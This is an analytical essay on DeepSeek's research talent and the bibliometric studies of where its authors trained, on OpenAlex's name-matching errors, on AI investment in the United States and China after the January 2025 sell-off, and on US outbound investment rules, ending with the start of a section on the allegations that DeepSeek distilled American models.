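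Of the 201 authors, 197 had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point, and 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Only 49 had ever had an American affiliation: 31 for a single year, nine for two to four years, and nine for five years or more. At the time of the study, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China could now produce world-class AI researchers by itself, and that the United States was training others who took their skills home.

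The V3 report lists 197 authors, including 30 who worked on data annotation and 17 in business and compliance, so the term "researchers" fits this group only loosely. DeepSeek had also published papers on models that work with images, although Zegart and Johnston believed the five papers were all of its published research. An affiliation in OpenAlex is only an address on a publication, so someone who took a bachelor's degree in California without publishing anything would count as never having left China.

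### Namesakes in the database

A more serious problem is that OpenAlex has to work out which papers belong to which person. The OpenAlex help page *Disambiguation* lists the clues its software uses: similar names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns and ORCID, an identifier that researchers can register for themselves. The software can mistakenly split one person's work across several profiles or merge several people into one.

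Merging different researchers into one profile is a particular risk with Chinese names, because many names written with different characters are spelled the same in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, a 2026 paper on matching Chinese names, tested an improved method that never merged two people when given the characters but sometimes did when given only pinyin. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives an extreme example from OpenAlex, where a single profile for Xiaohong Chen has 19,030 publications.

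Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, using AI-assisted web searches to establish which papers each scholar had written. In information and electronics, the field closest to AI, OpenAlex profiles included over 90% of the scholars' papers. But Zhao and Chen described the profiles' precision, the share of listed papers that the scholar actually wrote, as "not high" in any region.

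*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) offers more reassuring evidence. It reports a manual check of 100 machine-learning researchers, in which 96% of the OpenAlex profiles contained only the right person's papers. Those researchers had published at two leading conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese scientists took part, so the result probably overstates OpenAlex's accuracy for a team like DeepSeek's.

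The study's timing was also a problem. In October 2024, Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, told OpenAlex's users that a new link to ORCID had introduced matching errors, and that each error could cause others. He promised a fix in January 2025, and Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February.

OpenAlex can also list the wrong institution for a correctly identified author. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, describe a record in which the software had recorded organizations from a paper's funding statement as the author's employers. One of their own profiles listed eight incorrect institutions, and the other listed 11.

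Both kinds of error probably contributed to Zegart and Johnston's list of 65 American institutions. It includes Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, a maker of fuel cells, and Zero to Three, a nonprofit for infants and toddlers. It also includes Creative Commons, which publishes copyright licenses, and ORCID itself. Many papers mention those two organizations, but DeepSeek's engineers are very unlikely to have worked for either.

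In a July podcast (Hoover Institution, 2025), Zegart said she had expected the American ties of DeepSeek's researchers to cluster in the computer science departments at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, but had found some in medical and bioengineering programs. Her host, Elizabeth Economy, thought this reflected Liang's strategy of bringing together people from different fields. A simpler explanation is that some of these ties belong to other people with the same names.

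### Checking the careers one by one

Ryan Allen, who studies higher education at Soka University of America, used a slower method. He looked up individual DeepSeek researchers through their personal websites, LinkedIn pages and earlier publications, and listed their degrees in College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* He later published a journal version, *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (2025). His list covers eight people to whom Zegart and Johnston attribute time in the United States:

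| Researcher | Career according to Zegart and Johnston | Education according to Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica, a society for optics | University of Science and Technology of China, Tsinghua |
| Ruoyu Zhang | Started in the United States, moved to China | Peking University |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College, stayed in the United States | Tianjin University, Peking University |
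| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang, Tsinghua |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon, Singapore | Peking University |
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Microsoft Research in Britain | Sun Yat-sen University, in a joint program with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Zhiyu Wu | Several moves between China and the United States | Peking University |
| Liang Wenfeng | Several moves between China and the United States | Zhejiang University |

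None of the eight has an American degree on Allen's list. Allen recorded only degrees, so his findings don't rule out a few months as a visiting student at Michigan or Carnegie Mellon. But a short visit can't explain Xie's eight years, which probably belong to an optics researcher of the same name. Wang, who supposedly stayed in the United States, was a core contributor to R1. Minghua Zhang, one of the most influential people in Zegart and Johnston's data, supposedly spent over a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, which has a well-known climate scientist of the same name.

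### Which findings survive

Merging usually adds affiliations, so it can make someone who never left China appear to have been abroad, but it is much less likely to hide time spent abroad. The 55% with only Chinese affiliations is therefore probably too low, unless many people studied abroad without publishing there. Allen's results suggest that few did. He looked for 31 people and found where 22 of them had studied. Only two of the 22 had degrees from outside China (counting Hong Kong as part of it): Zizheng Pan from Monash University in Australia, and Xingchao Liu from the University of Texas at Austin. The nine he couldn't trace may be different, and his sample favors core contributors. Still, two quite different methods both indicate that Chinese universities trained most of the team.

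Zegart and Johnston call this pipeline "entirely domestic," which goes a little too far, because some of DeepSeek's researchers learned from an American company without leaving China. Allen also identified 13 of the researchers' academic advisers and mentors. Eight of them had no foreign degree, which surprised him, but four worked at Microsoft, three of them in its Asian research laboratory.

The figures on American experience are much weaker. One stray paper is enough to give a researcher one year at an American institution, and 31 of the 49 had exactly one year. Some of these visits must be real, since Allen found a contributor to R1 who had been a visiting student at Stanford, but the totals don't show how many. Careful migration studies guard against this problem. *International Migration in Academia and Citation Performance* (2021), on researchers in Germany, describes checking suspicious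 profiles separately before counting any moves. It then counts a move only when the country on most of a person's papers changes from one year to another.

Zegart and Johnston also found that the authors with American ties were the most accomplished, averaging about 2,200 citations compared with 1,059 for all authors. Merging different people's records would produce the same pattern by itself. If OpenAlex merges the records of an engineer in Hangzhou and a doctor in Boston, the engineer gains both an American affiliation and the doctor's citations.

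Even perfect data on these people could not be used to estimate how often Chinese researchers return from the United States. The sample included only people who had worked on papers for a company in China, so nearly all of those who had been to America had come back, and researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford were left out.

### Citations at DeepSeek and OpenAI

Zegart and Johnston disputed news reports that presented DeepSeek's staff as brilliant but inexperienced. They compared the DeepSeek authors with the 265 people listed in the system card for OpenAI's o1, a document on the model's safety and testing. They focused particularly on the 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers, whom they called the Key Team. One of their measures was the h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each.

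| Group | People | Mean citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, all with profiles | 211 | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Key Team | 31 | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI, o1 system card | 265 | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

OpenAI's mean citation count is nearly three times the Key Team's, but its median is lower. A few famous researchers can greatly raise the mean, while the median is the citation count of the person in the middle. For example, five authors with 100, 200, 338, 500 and 20,877 citations have a median of 338 and a mean of 4,403, the same as OpenAI's. Without the most cited author, the mean would be 285.

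The figures therefore suggest that citations at OpenAI are concentrated in fewer people. Zegart and Johnston went further, arguing that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published and more consistently cited, but they compared DeepSeek's most persistent contributors, 14% of the total, with everyone on OpenAI's list. When all authors on both sides are included, OpenAI also leads in median citations, 338 to 249, and DeepSeek leads in median h-index by only one point.

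Citations are also a poor measure of experience here. Each citation of the V2 paper counts for all of its roughly 150 authors, including the annotators, and members of the Key Team gain citations from all five papers. OpenAI publishes much less of its research, so its employees can have years of relevant experience but few citations. Merged profiles also inflate the totals. The median DeepSeek author has 24 publications and the mean is 61, which is a lot for a young team that includes data annotators.

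Allen found that many of the people he looked up had published serious research since graduate school. This supports Zegart's milder remark in the podcast that DeepSeek's people were young but not inexperienced, though it doesn't show that they were more experienced than OpenAI's.

### The 2026 update

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers. It added the papers on V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek's models of December 2025 and April 2026, which brought the number of DeepSeek authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only Chinese ones and 80 had an American one. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China, and the length of a stay in the United States did not predict whether a person returned.

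The drop from 55.2% to 53.5% is too small to be meaningful with data of this quality. Like the 2025 figures, the 70.3% is not a general return rate. If anything it looks low, because it implies that almost three in ten of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up elsewhere. Some will have left the company, but others probably have incorrect profiles.

The number of people with American ties also rose oddly fast, by 31, while the number with known affiliations rose by 70. If the older records had stayed the same, 44% of the newly added people would have had American ties, even though the company recruits mainly on Chinese campuses.

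Median citations for the whole group rose from 249 to 681. Johnston and Zegart attribute this partly to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 work received, and they are surely right. The increase therefore mostly measures the models' fame and provides little information about who built them.

In the update, the Key Team's median rises from roughly 700 to 1,200, but the 2025 paper put the starting figure at 501. Hoover's summary doesn't explain the difference. A change in membership should not be the reason, because the update still counts 31 people, and anyone who worked on all seven papers must also have worked on the first five.

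Johnston and Zegart most likely recalculated the earlier figure from profiles that OpenAlex had since changed. This would also explain why 14 of the 28 Key Team members with known affiliations had only Chinese ones in 2025, compared with ten of 31 in 2026. If these are the same people, at least four of them acquired a foreign affiliation within about a year, while still contributing to DeepSeek's papers. Changes in the database are more plausible than four moves abroad. However, Luo Fuli, a member of the 2025 Key Team, had already left DeepSeek by the time of the R1 paper. It would be a little surprising to find her on V4, so the update may have matched names or defined the team differently.

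OpenAlex had not solved its problem by then. In May 2026, Augustyn (2026) complained in *Significant errors in author information* that his team had found several errors with very little searching. One record apparently combined a biomedical researcher with someone who had published a paper on metal alloys. Another user replied that anyone who depended on author records was right not to trust the data.

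### How DeepSeek hires, and what changed after R1

DeepSeek recruits at leading Chinese universities, especially Peking and Zhejiang. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, whom Allen quotes, wrote in January 2025 that it often hired people without a fixed role and allegedly offered promising candidates over $1.3 million. The pay claim is hearsay, but the rest of this account fits Allen's list of degrees, which includes nine graduate degrees from Peking University and four from Tsinghua. Young local recruits also suited the freedom Liang gave his researchers, because they had fewer habits to unlearn. Nearly everyone on the list had joined before the shock, so DeepSeek did not adopt these practices in response to it.

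After R1, keeping these people became harder and more important. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* mentions reports from unnamed insiders that a few prominent employees had to surrender their passports and could no longer travel freely. This is plausible for a company that had suddenly become a national asset, but the evidence is weak. The reports don't establish who imposed the restriction or how many people it affected, and there is no sign that anybody turned down a foreign job because of it.

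Americans were openly interested in such hires. In the week of the sell-off, Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told senators, "Let's steal their best engineers." Examples of anyone doing so are hard to find. The departures that are easiest to document came before the shock. College Towns lists six contributors to R1 who had left DeepSeek by the time the paper appeared. One of them, Luo, later led the AI model team at the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. R1's success can't have caused these people to leave, though it probably made them more valuable to their next employers.

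Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* reports that China's government wants fewer young Chinese people to go abroad to study and work.

### Meta's hiring drive

Meta reacted to R1 more strongly than most American companies. According to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted*, Meta's executives reportedly panicked because they feared that Llama 4, then in development, would not perform as well as R1. Engineers then raced to add reasoning to the model. Meta botched the launch of Llama 4 in April 2025, and within months Mark Zuckerberg was assembling a new "superintelligence" team. He hired Alexandr Wang to lead it and offered researchers at OpenAI, Google and other rivals some of the largest pay packages the industry had seen.

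If the reports are accurate, DeepSeek directly caused the panic at Meta. Meta had more to lose from R1 than its rivals did, because Llama had been the leading family of open-weight models and a free Chinese model was now better. DeepSeek's connection to Meta's hiring drive is weaker. The drive started about five months after R1's release but much sooner after Llama 4's failure, and Meta was already behind OpenAI on reasoning models before R1 came out.

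Zuckerberg recruited mainly from American competitors, whose methods were secret. DeepSeek had published its methods, so Meta could learn them without hiring anyone. R1 probably made Meta's leaders notice their problem sooner, but they would have had strong reasons to hire without it.

### Who stays in the United States

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) examined how many Chinese researchers leave the country. They used an earlier sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. Exactly 100 of them had taken their first degrees in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

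This is almost the opposite of the impression the DeepSeek studies give, and it is much better evidence on retention. The sample is small, but even a generous margin of error leaves a large majority in the United States. The figure is also close to the traditional long-term stay rate of around 90% among Chinese students who came for doctorates.

Of the few who left, however, two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot in China in 2023. DeepSeek had nothing to do with that decision, and Sheehan and Zhuang's comparison of 2019 with 2025 can't show whether R1 persuaded anyone else to leave. They do think the chance to work on frontier models in China now attracts researchers home. R1 is a good advertisement for that work, but the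 work was already attracting researchers before R1 was released.

New arrivals are a bigger concern. Between the NeurIPS conferences of 2019 and 2022, people with first degrees from China rose from 29% of the sampled authors to nearly half. The share of authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers were apparently choosing not to leave China. This change was already under way in 2023, which is why DeepSeek could find good people in Hangzhou and Beijing.

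American policy had given them reasons to stay in China. From 2018 the US government restricted some student visas, and Chinese applicants faced long delays when renewing theirs. Since 2020 the government has also restricted entry for students from universities with ties to the Chinese military. Five of the people on Allen's list earned their first degrees at such universities, including Shao, a core contributor to R1. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

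The policy became more erratic in 2025. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, and in September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The official reasons for these decisions were security, relations with China and the protection of American workers, not DeepSeek.

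### The case for keeping researchers, and the security objection

In a May 2025 policy brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, Zegart and Johnston argued that chip controls alone could not preserve the American lead. They wanted the United States to compete harder to attract and keep foreign researchers, and to improve science and mathematics teaching in its schools. Zegart later also called for a national computing infrastructure for universities. Sheehan and Zhuang recommended much the same, with more emphasis on research grants and predictable visas.

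DeepSeek is weaker evidence for retaining foreign graduates in the United States than Zegart and Johnston thought. If most of its researchers never studied there, better treatment of foreign graduates would not have kept them away from DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston's most reliable finding supports the other half of their program, training more people at home, and perhaps attracting Chinese students before they settle into careers in China. School reform is slow, though, because a child who gets better mathematics teaching at ten won't be writing AI papers for another decade or more.

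The objection to recruiting more Chinese researchers is that some may pass on what they learn, willingly or because the Chinese government pressures them or their families. This worry is easy to understand if knowledge is, as Zegart calls it, "the ultimate portable weapon." Allen notes that Chinese programs to bring researchers home, such as the Thousand Talents Plan, had already raised national security concerns. But Sheehan and Zhuang point out that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States collapsed on further investigation.

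One compromise would be to admit these researchers but keep them to nonsensitive work. This makes sense for universities, which publish most of their research anyway. It is less attractive for the leading AI companies, where the best researchers want to work and nearly all the important work is sensitive. A strict rule there would turn away many of the people the United States most wants to attract.

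By Sheehan and Zhuang's figures, if the United States had turned away all 100 researchers to stop ten from taking their skills to China, it would also have lost the 87 who stayed. Some would presumably have gone to work for Chinese companies instead. This favors checking people who apply for sensitive jobs over excluding a whole nationality. It doesn't settle the matter, though, because a single person with access to a leading company's secrets could do more damage than the average researcher does good.

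Funders and universities check researchers for links to organizations on government watch lists, and some of these checks rely on the same kind of data as the Hoover studies. They need care, because a wrong affiliation that would only distort a percentage in a study of DeepSeek could lead a funder to deny an applicant a grant. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes how its staff removed 6,191 false matches to listed organizations, most of them caused by similar names. It advises analysts never to treat a match as proof of a connection.

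## Investment after the sell-off in the United States and China

Even at the salaries Meta offered, researchers cost AI companies far less than computing power. The investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 thought companies would need less computing power than planned. Instead, spending on computing power rose greatly in the United States and, on a smaller scale, in China. The reasons for the increase, and how much DeepSeek contributed to it, are less clear.

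### American spending on data centers and chips

The large American technology companies did not cut their investment plans after the sell-off. On the Friday before it, Meta had forecast capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centers and chips) of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025, and it kept that forecast the following week. Microsoft kept its plan to spend $80 billion in its fiscal year. In the first week of February, Alphabet announced $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. The four companies planned to spend roughly $320 billion in total, and they went on to spend much more.

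| Year | Capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | +65% |
| 2026, as planned in April | $695–725 billion | +70% to +77% |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the companies' results and include leased equipment. Two other counts for 2025 are lower, but both predate the final results. TheStreet Pro's *Major Capital Spending Ramps Confirmed by Big Tech Holdings* put the four companies' spending at $360 billion, and Otto (2026), in *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview*, gave $383 billion for a group that also included Apple. The $725 billion for 2026, from Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026), is the sum of the top of each company's range, according to the breakdown in Allmind's summary of the article. The bottom of the ranges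 adds up to $695 billion. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Investors kept underestimating the increase. In late 2025 the market expected the four companies to spend $420 billion in 2026, according to TheStreet Pro. By April 2026, estimates of AI-related spending had passed $600 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. The companies' own plans were higher, and Alphabet later added $15 billion to its plan.

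Nvidia's fiscal year ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the sell-off, so its last quarter is a convenient baseline. Revenue in that quarter was $39.3 billion. According to Taboga, it was $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. In the quarter to 25 October 2026 it reached $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers (Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026)). Quarterly revenue had almost tripled in 21 months.

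Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, with no sales of data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is 12% more than in the third quarter, but the fourth quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would grow only about 4%, compared with 20% in the third quarter. Companies often forecast cautiously, so this is at most a hint of a slowdown.

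Sherwood News calculated in January 2026 that Nvidia's shares had risen 60% since the sell-off, apparently measuring from the price after the 17% fall. On that basis, someone who bought on the Friday before the fall would have gained about a third.

### Whether the Jevons argument was right

Satya Nadella and others had responded to the sell-off by arguing that cheaper AI would increase total demand for chips, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Taboga writes of the later demand for chips, "This is Jevons paradox in practice." The growth in spending fits this argument, but the paradox also requires lower prices to have caused the growth.

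The total computing power needed to run models depends on the number of tasks, the tokens per task, and the computing per token. DeepSeek reduced the computing per token. Suppose it falls to a tenth and the lower price triples the number of tasks. Total demand for computing then falls by 70%, contrary to the Jevons argument. If tasks also use five times as many tokens because models reason more before answering, total demand instead rises by half. Someone who looked only at Nvidia's revenue would mistake this increase for the Jevons paradox, although it depends on longer tasks as well as lower prices.

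Something like this probably happened. Taboga himself mentions that reasoning models and agents raised the number of tokens per task. An agent that writes software may read files, run tests and correct its mistakes for hours, which a chatbot of 2024 could not do at any price. Customers were also willing to pay for quality. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, even though they cost several times as much as open models and customers could easily switch. Liang also had the impression that DeepSeek's customers would hardly respond to another price cut.

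Still, price and ability are not fully separate. A task that took an agent a million output tokens would have cost $60 at o1's price and about $2 at R1's, so many uses of agents would make no sense at 2024 prices. The Jevons argument looks stronger for this kind of work than for ordinary chat.

Companies did much of this spending to meet demand they expected years later and to train larger models, which they hoped would give them an advantage over each other, rather than to serve current use of AI. They had planned most of the 2025 spending before R1 came out. Nvidia could not make chips fast enough for much of this period, so its sales partly reflected how quickly its suppliers could expand.

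Nvidia's latest results show demand spreading beyond the biggest buyers. Sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, while sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 70%, based on totals from secwatch.observer. This would fit with cheaper AI attracting new customers, but some of the smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, rent their chips to the same few AI developers and technology companies.

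Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected demand for chips to shrink were wrong. Demand grew, as those who cited Jevons had predicted, but the evidence that lower prices caused the growth is much weaker. New abilities seem to have mattered more, and nobody can observe how much companies would have spent if DeepSeek had never released R1.

### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

Shares fell sharply again in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, considerably more than on 27 January 2025. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares then fell about 13% after its record results. This drop is hard to interpret because the company also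 faced an accounting investigation and had just lost its founder, Jensen Huang, as chief executive.

Investors now feared that technology companies were buying too many chips, almost the reverse of their worries in January 2025. According to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, Alphabet reported the largest quarterly profit in its history and raised its spending forecast, and its shares fell more than 7%. Reuters attributed the drop on 5 November to doubts about financing and returns on AI, and to the possibility that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

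None of this makes the original prediction correct, because Nvidia's revenue was still growing. If companies cut back in 2027 because AI earns too little, investors who sold in January 2025 will have been right that the plans were too large, but for a different reason. Cheap Chinese models could plausibly contribute to those cuts by limiting what American developers can charge, but a fall in share prices is not evidence of that link.

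### The rise in Chinese technology shares

Chinese technology shares rose only slightly on the day of the American sell-off, and markets then closed for the Lunar New Year. The larger rise came in February. By mid-March the Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers 30 large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, was up by roughly a third since the start of the year. Alibaba's shares had risen more than 60% by 21 February.

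DeepSeek probably deserves some of the credit for the rise in Chinese technology shares. They climbed in early February even though a new American tariff of 10% on Chinese goods took effect on the 4th. The main index of large companies in Shanghai and Shenzhen ended the first quarter slightly lower, so general optimism about the Chinese economy does not fully explain the rise. Investors had valued Chinese technology companies cheaply for years, partly because they expected the companies to fall behind in AI, and R1 gave them a reason to reconsider.

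From the middle of February, other causes were at least as important. On 14 February, Reuters reported that President Xi Jinping would meet leading entrepreneurs, and the index rose more than 5% that day. Liang attended the meeting in Beijing on 17 February, along with the heads of Huawei, Tencent, BYD and Xiaomi, but the guest who mattered most to investors was Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder. Regulators had stopped the listing of his financial company, Ant Group, in November 2020, at the start of a long campaign against big internet companies. His presence in the front row suggested that the campaign was over.

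In February, Alibaba confirmed that Apple would use its AI in iPhones sold in China, and on the 20th it reported faster growth in its cloud business. Its shares rose about 14% in Hong Kong the next day.

Roughly half of the index's gain to mid-March came before 14 February, and some of that came before the sell-off, so half is a generous estimate of DeepSeek's direct share. R1 may also have had an indirect effect, because investors probably took Alibaba's AI plans more seriously after seeing what another company in the same city had done. Without Xi's meeting, though, many would have hesitated to buy Chinese technology shares however good the models were. An event study could not easily separate the effects of R1 and the meeting, because both lasted for weeks and favored the same companies.

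The rise was also fragile. The index fell about 17% on 7 April 2025, after Trump announced much higher tariffs, but it recovered and ended the year about 23% higher.

### Alibaba's spending, state funds and the Hong Kong listings

On 24 February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. Although the announcement came four weeks after the shock, it roughly continued a pace of spending that the company had reached before R1. Alibaba spent about 32 billion yuan on capital projects in the last quarter of 2024, and twelve quarters at that rate come to 384 billion yuan.

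Chinese state investment in technology also began before R1. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), was in place by mid-January 2025, shortly before R1's release. In March the government announced a venture capital fund for advanced technology, which it expected to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) from public and private sources over 20 years. R1 may have helped officials argue for this fund, but China had been using similar state funds in the chip industry since 2014.

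Two of DeepSeek's rivals went public a year after the shock. Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 after raising HK$4.35 billion ($558 million). MiniMax followed the next day with HK$4.8 billion ($619 million), and its shares doubled on their debut. Both have since started preparing to list on the mainland, according to *150 Billion Yuan Raised in Half a Year* (Kong, 2026). Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, after a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion.

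DeepSeek made investors interested in Chinese AI models, but its free models made it harder for these companies to charge for theirs. Zhipu and MiniMax raised about $1.2 billion between them, less than Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend on an average day in 2026.

### DeepSeek's own fundraising

DeepSeek began talks with outside investors in April 2026 and closed its first round in June at about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion (Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang contributed 20 billion yuan, which kept him firmly in control. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Kong also lists around 3 billion each from NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital, and gives the total as 51 billion. The state AI fund took part too, but these figures leave only about 4 billion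 yuan for it and all other investors, so the government gained a stake in DeepSeek while supplying very little of the money.

In July DeepSeek wanted to raise at least 10 billion yuan in its second round, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026), before Liang suspended the talks over the leaked minutes. ChinaTalk wrote that he also postponed the company's planned share listing. By late August he had resumed the round with a target of 50 billion yuan. On 22 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepSeek had raised $15 billion, nearly twice its initial target (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026)).

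Company registration records appeared in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion). The records do not give the amount raised, but 17.3% of that valuation is about 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion in earlier press reports. Tencent and funds backed by CATL were again the largest investors. The state-owned phone company China Mobile and an entity under state-controlled Citic Securities each provided 7.7% of the money, or about 8 billion yuan, which is more than the state AI fund could have invested in June.

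The delay to the listing was short. In July, people expected DeepSeek to file as early as the end of the year. By October, the plan was again to file in late 2026 and list in 2027 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's section for technology companies. Kong reports that DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer from the investment firm Hillhouse in September.

DeepSeek wants the money largely for computing power. It plans to add about one gigawatt of capacity, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026), and has raised the prices it charges developers. Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. DeepSeek would probably pay less in China, but the $22 billion from its two rounds would cover less than half of Huang's estimate. The planned expansion is also some of the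 best evidence against the reasoning behind the sell-off, because the company that knew most about training models cheaply had concluded that it needed many more chips.

### Foreign investors and the American limits

Foreign investors returned cautiously to Chinese shares. In February 2025 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could eventually attract $200 billion of new investment to Chinese shares. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, counted about $51 billion of foreign purchases in the first ten months of 2025, up from $11 billion in all of 2024. Mainland Chinese investors bought far more, with net purchases of about HK$1.4 trillion ($180 billion) in 2025 through the trading link with Hong Kong, so the revaluation of Chinese technology was mostly due to Chinese investors. A few foreign institutions also invested in new companies. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority,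 for example, backed MiniMax's listing.

American investors faced legal limits as well. The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before R1's release. It bans some private American investments in Chinese AI and requires investors to report others, depending on a system's purpose and how much computing its training took (WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026)). The general threshold is 10²⁵ operations for a ban and 10²³ for a report. For systems built for military use or mass surveillance, the ban applies regardless of the amount of computing.

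Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the amount that triggers the investment ban. Judged only by the computing threshold, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek in January 2025 if it told the Treasury. This made no practical difference because DeepSeek wasn't selling a stake, but it shows a weakness in the rule. A threshold based on computing favors developers who get more out of each chip.

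The rule was also hard to apply to companies that relocated. In April 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. The Treasury looked into the deal but struggled to justify its review after Manus moved to Singapore, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much stricter version, which Congress had required in a December 2025 law. It would drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, including software agents, robots and self-driving cars. A company could also count as Chinese if it does most of its business in China, wherever its headquarters are. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury abandoned thresholds because AI is changing too fast for any single measure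 to identify advanced models. The public can comment until 7 December, and the final rule is due by 13 March 2027.

Both versions make a large exception for publicly traded shares. Wiseman and Tang (2026) explain in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would apply only to deals above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American fund that could not invest in a small Chinese startup could still buy shares in Alibaba or MiniMax. The exception makes some sense if the aim is to stop American venture investors from passing on expertise and contacts along with their money. But the restrictions do much less to keep American capital out of Chinese AI, especially as more leading developers go public.

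## The allegation that DeepSeek copied American models

The US government used investment rules to try to keep American money and expertise from Chinese AI developers. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek got the expertise another way, by training its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

If R1 had learned to reason from o1, it would be much weaker evidence of the strength of Chinese research, and American companies could hope to protect their lead by guarding access to their models. In April 2026 The Next Web described the US government as asking how much of DeepSeek's efficiency "was earned and how much was extracted." The public evidence suggests DeepSeek used American models against their owners' rules, at least after R1. But copying doesn't explain R1's low cost, and it was probably not the main source of R1's reasoning ability.

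### Four kinds of conduct

People on both sides of the dispute often ran four different things together.

| Conduct | What it involves | Public evidence about DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up chatbot text from the web | A developer's web crawl includes pages where people have posted a chatbot's answers | DeepSeek acknowledges this for V3's base model |
| Deliberate distillation | A developer collects a rival model's outputs in order to train on them | OpenAI and Anthropic allege it, but have not shown that such outputs went into R1 |
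| Breach of terms of service | A user breaks the provider's rules on who may use a model and for what | OpenAI and Anthropic describe accounts that they link to DeepSeek employees |
| Theft of weights | Someone copies the trained parameters from the developer's computers | None |

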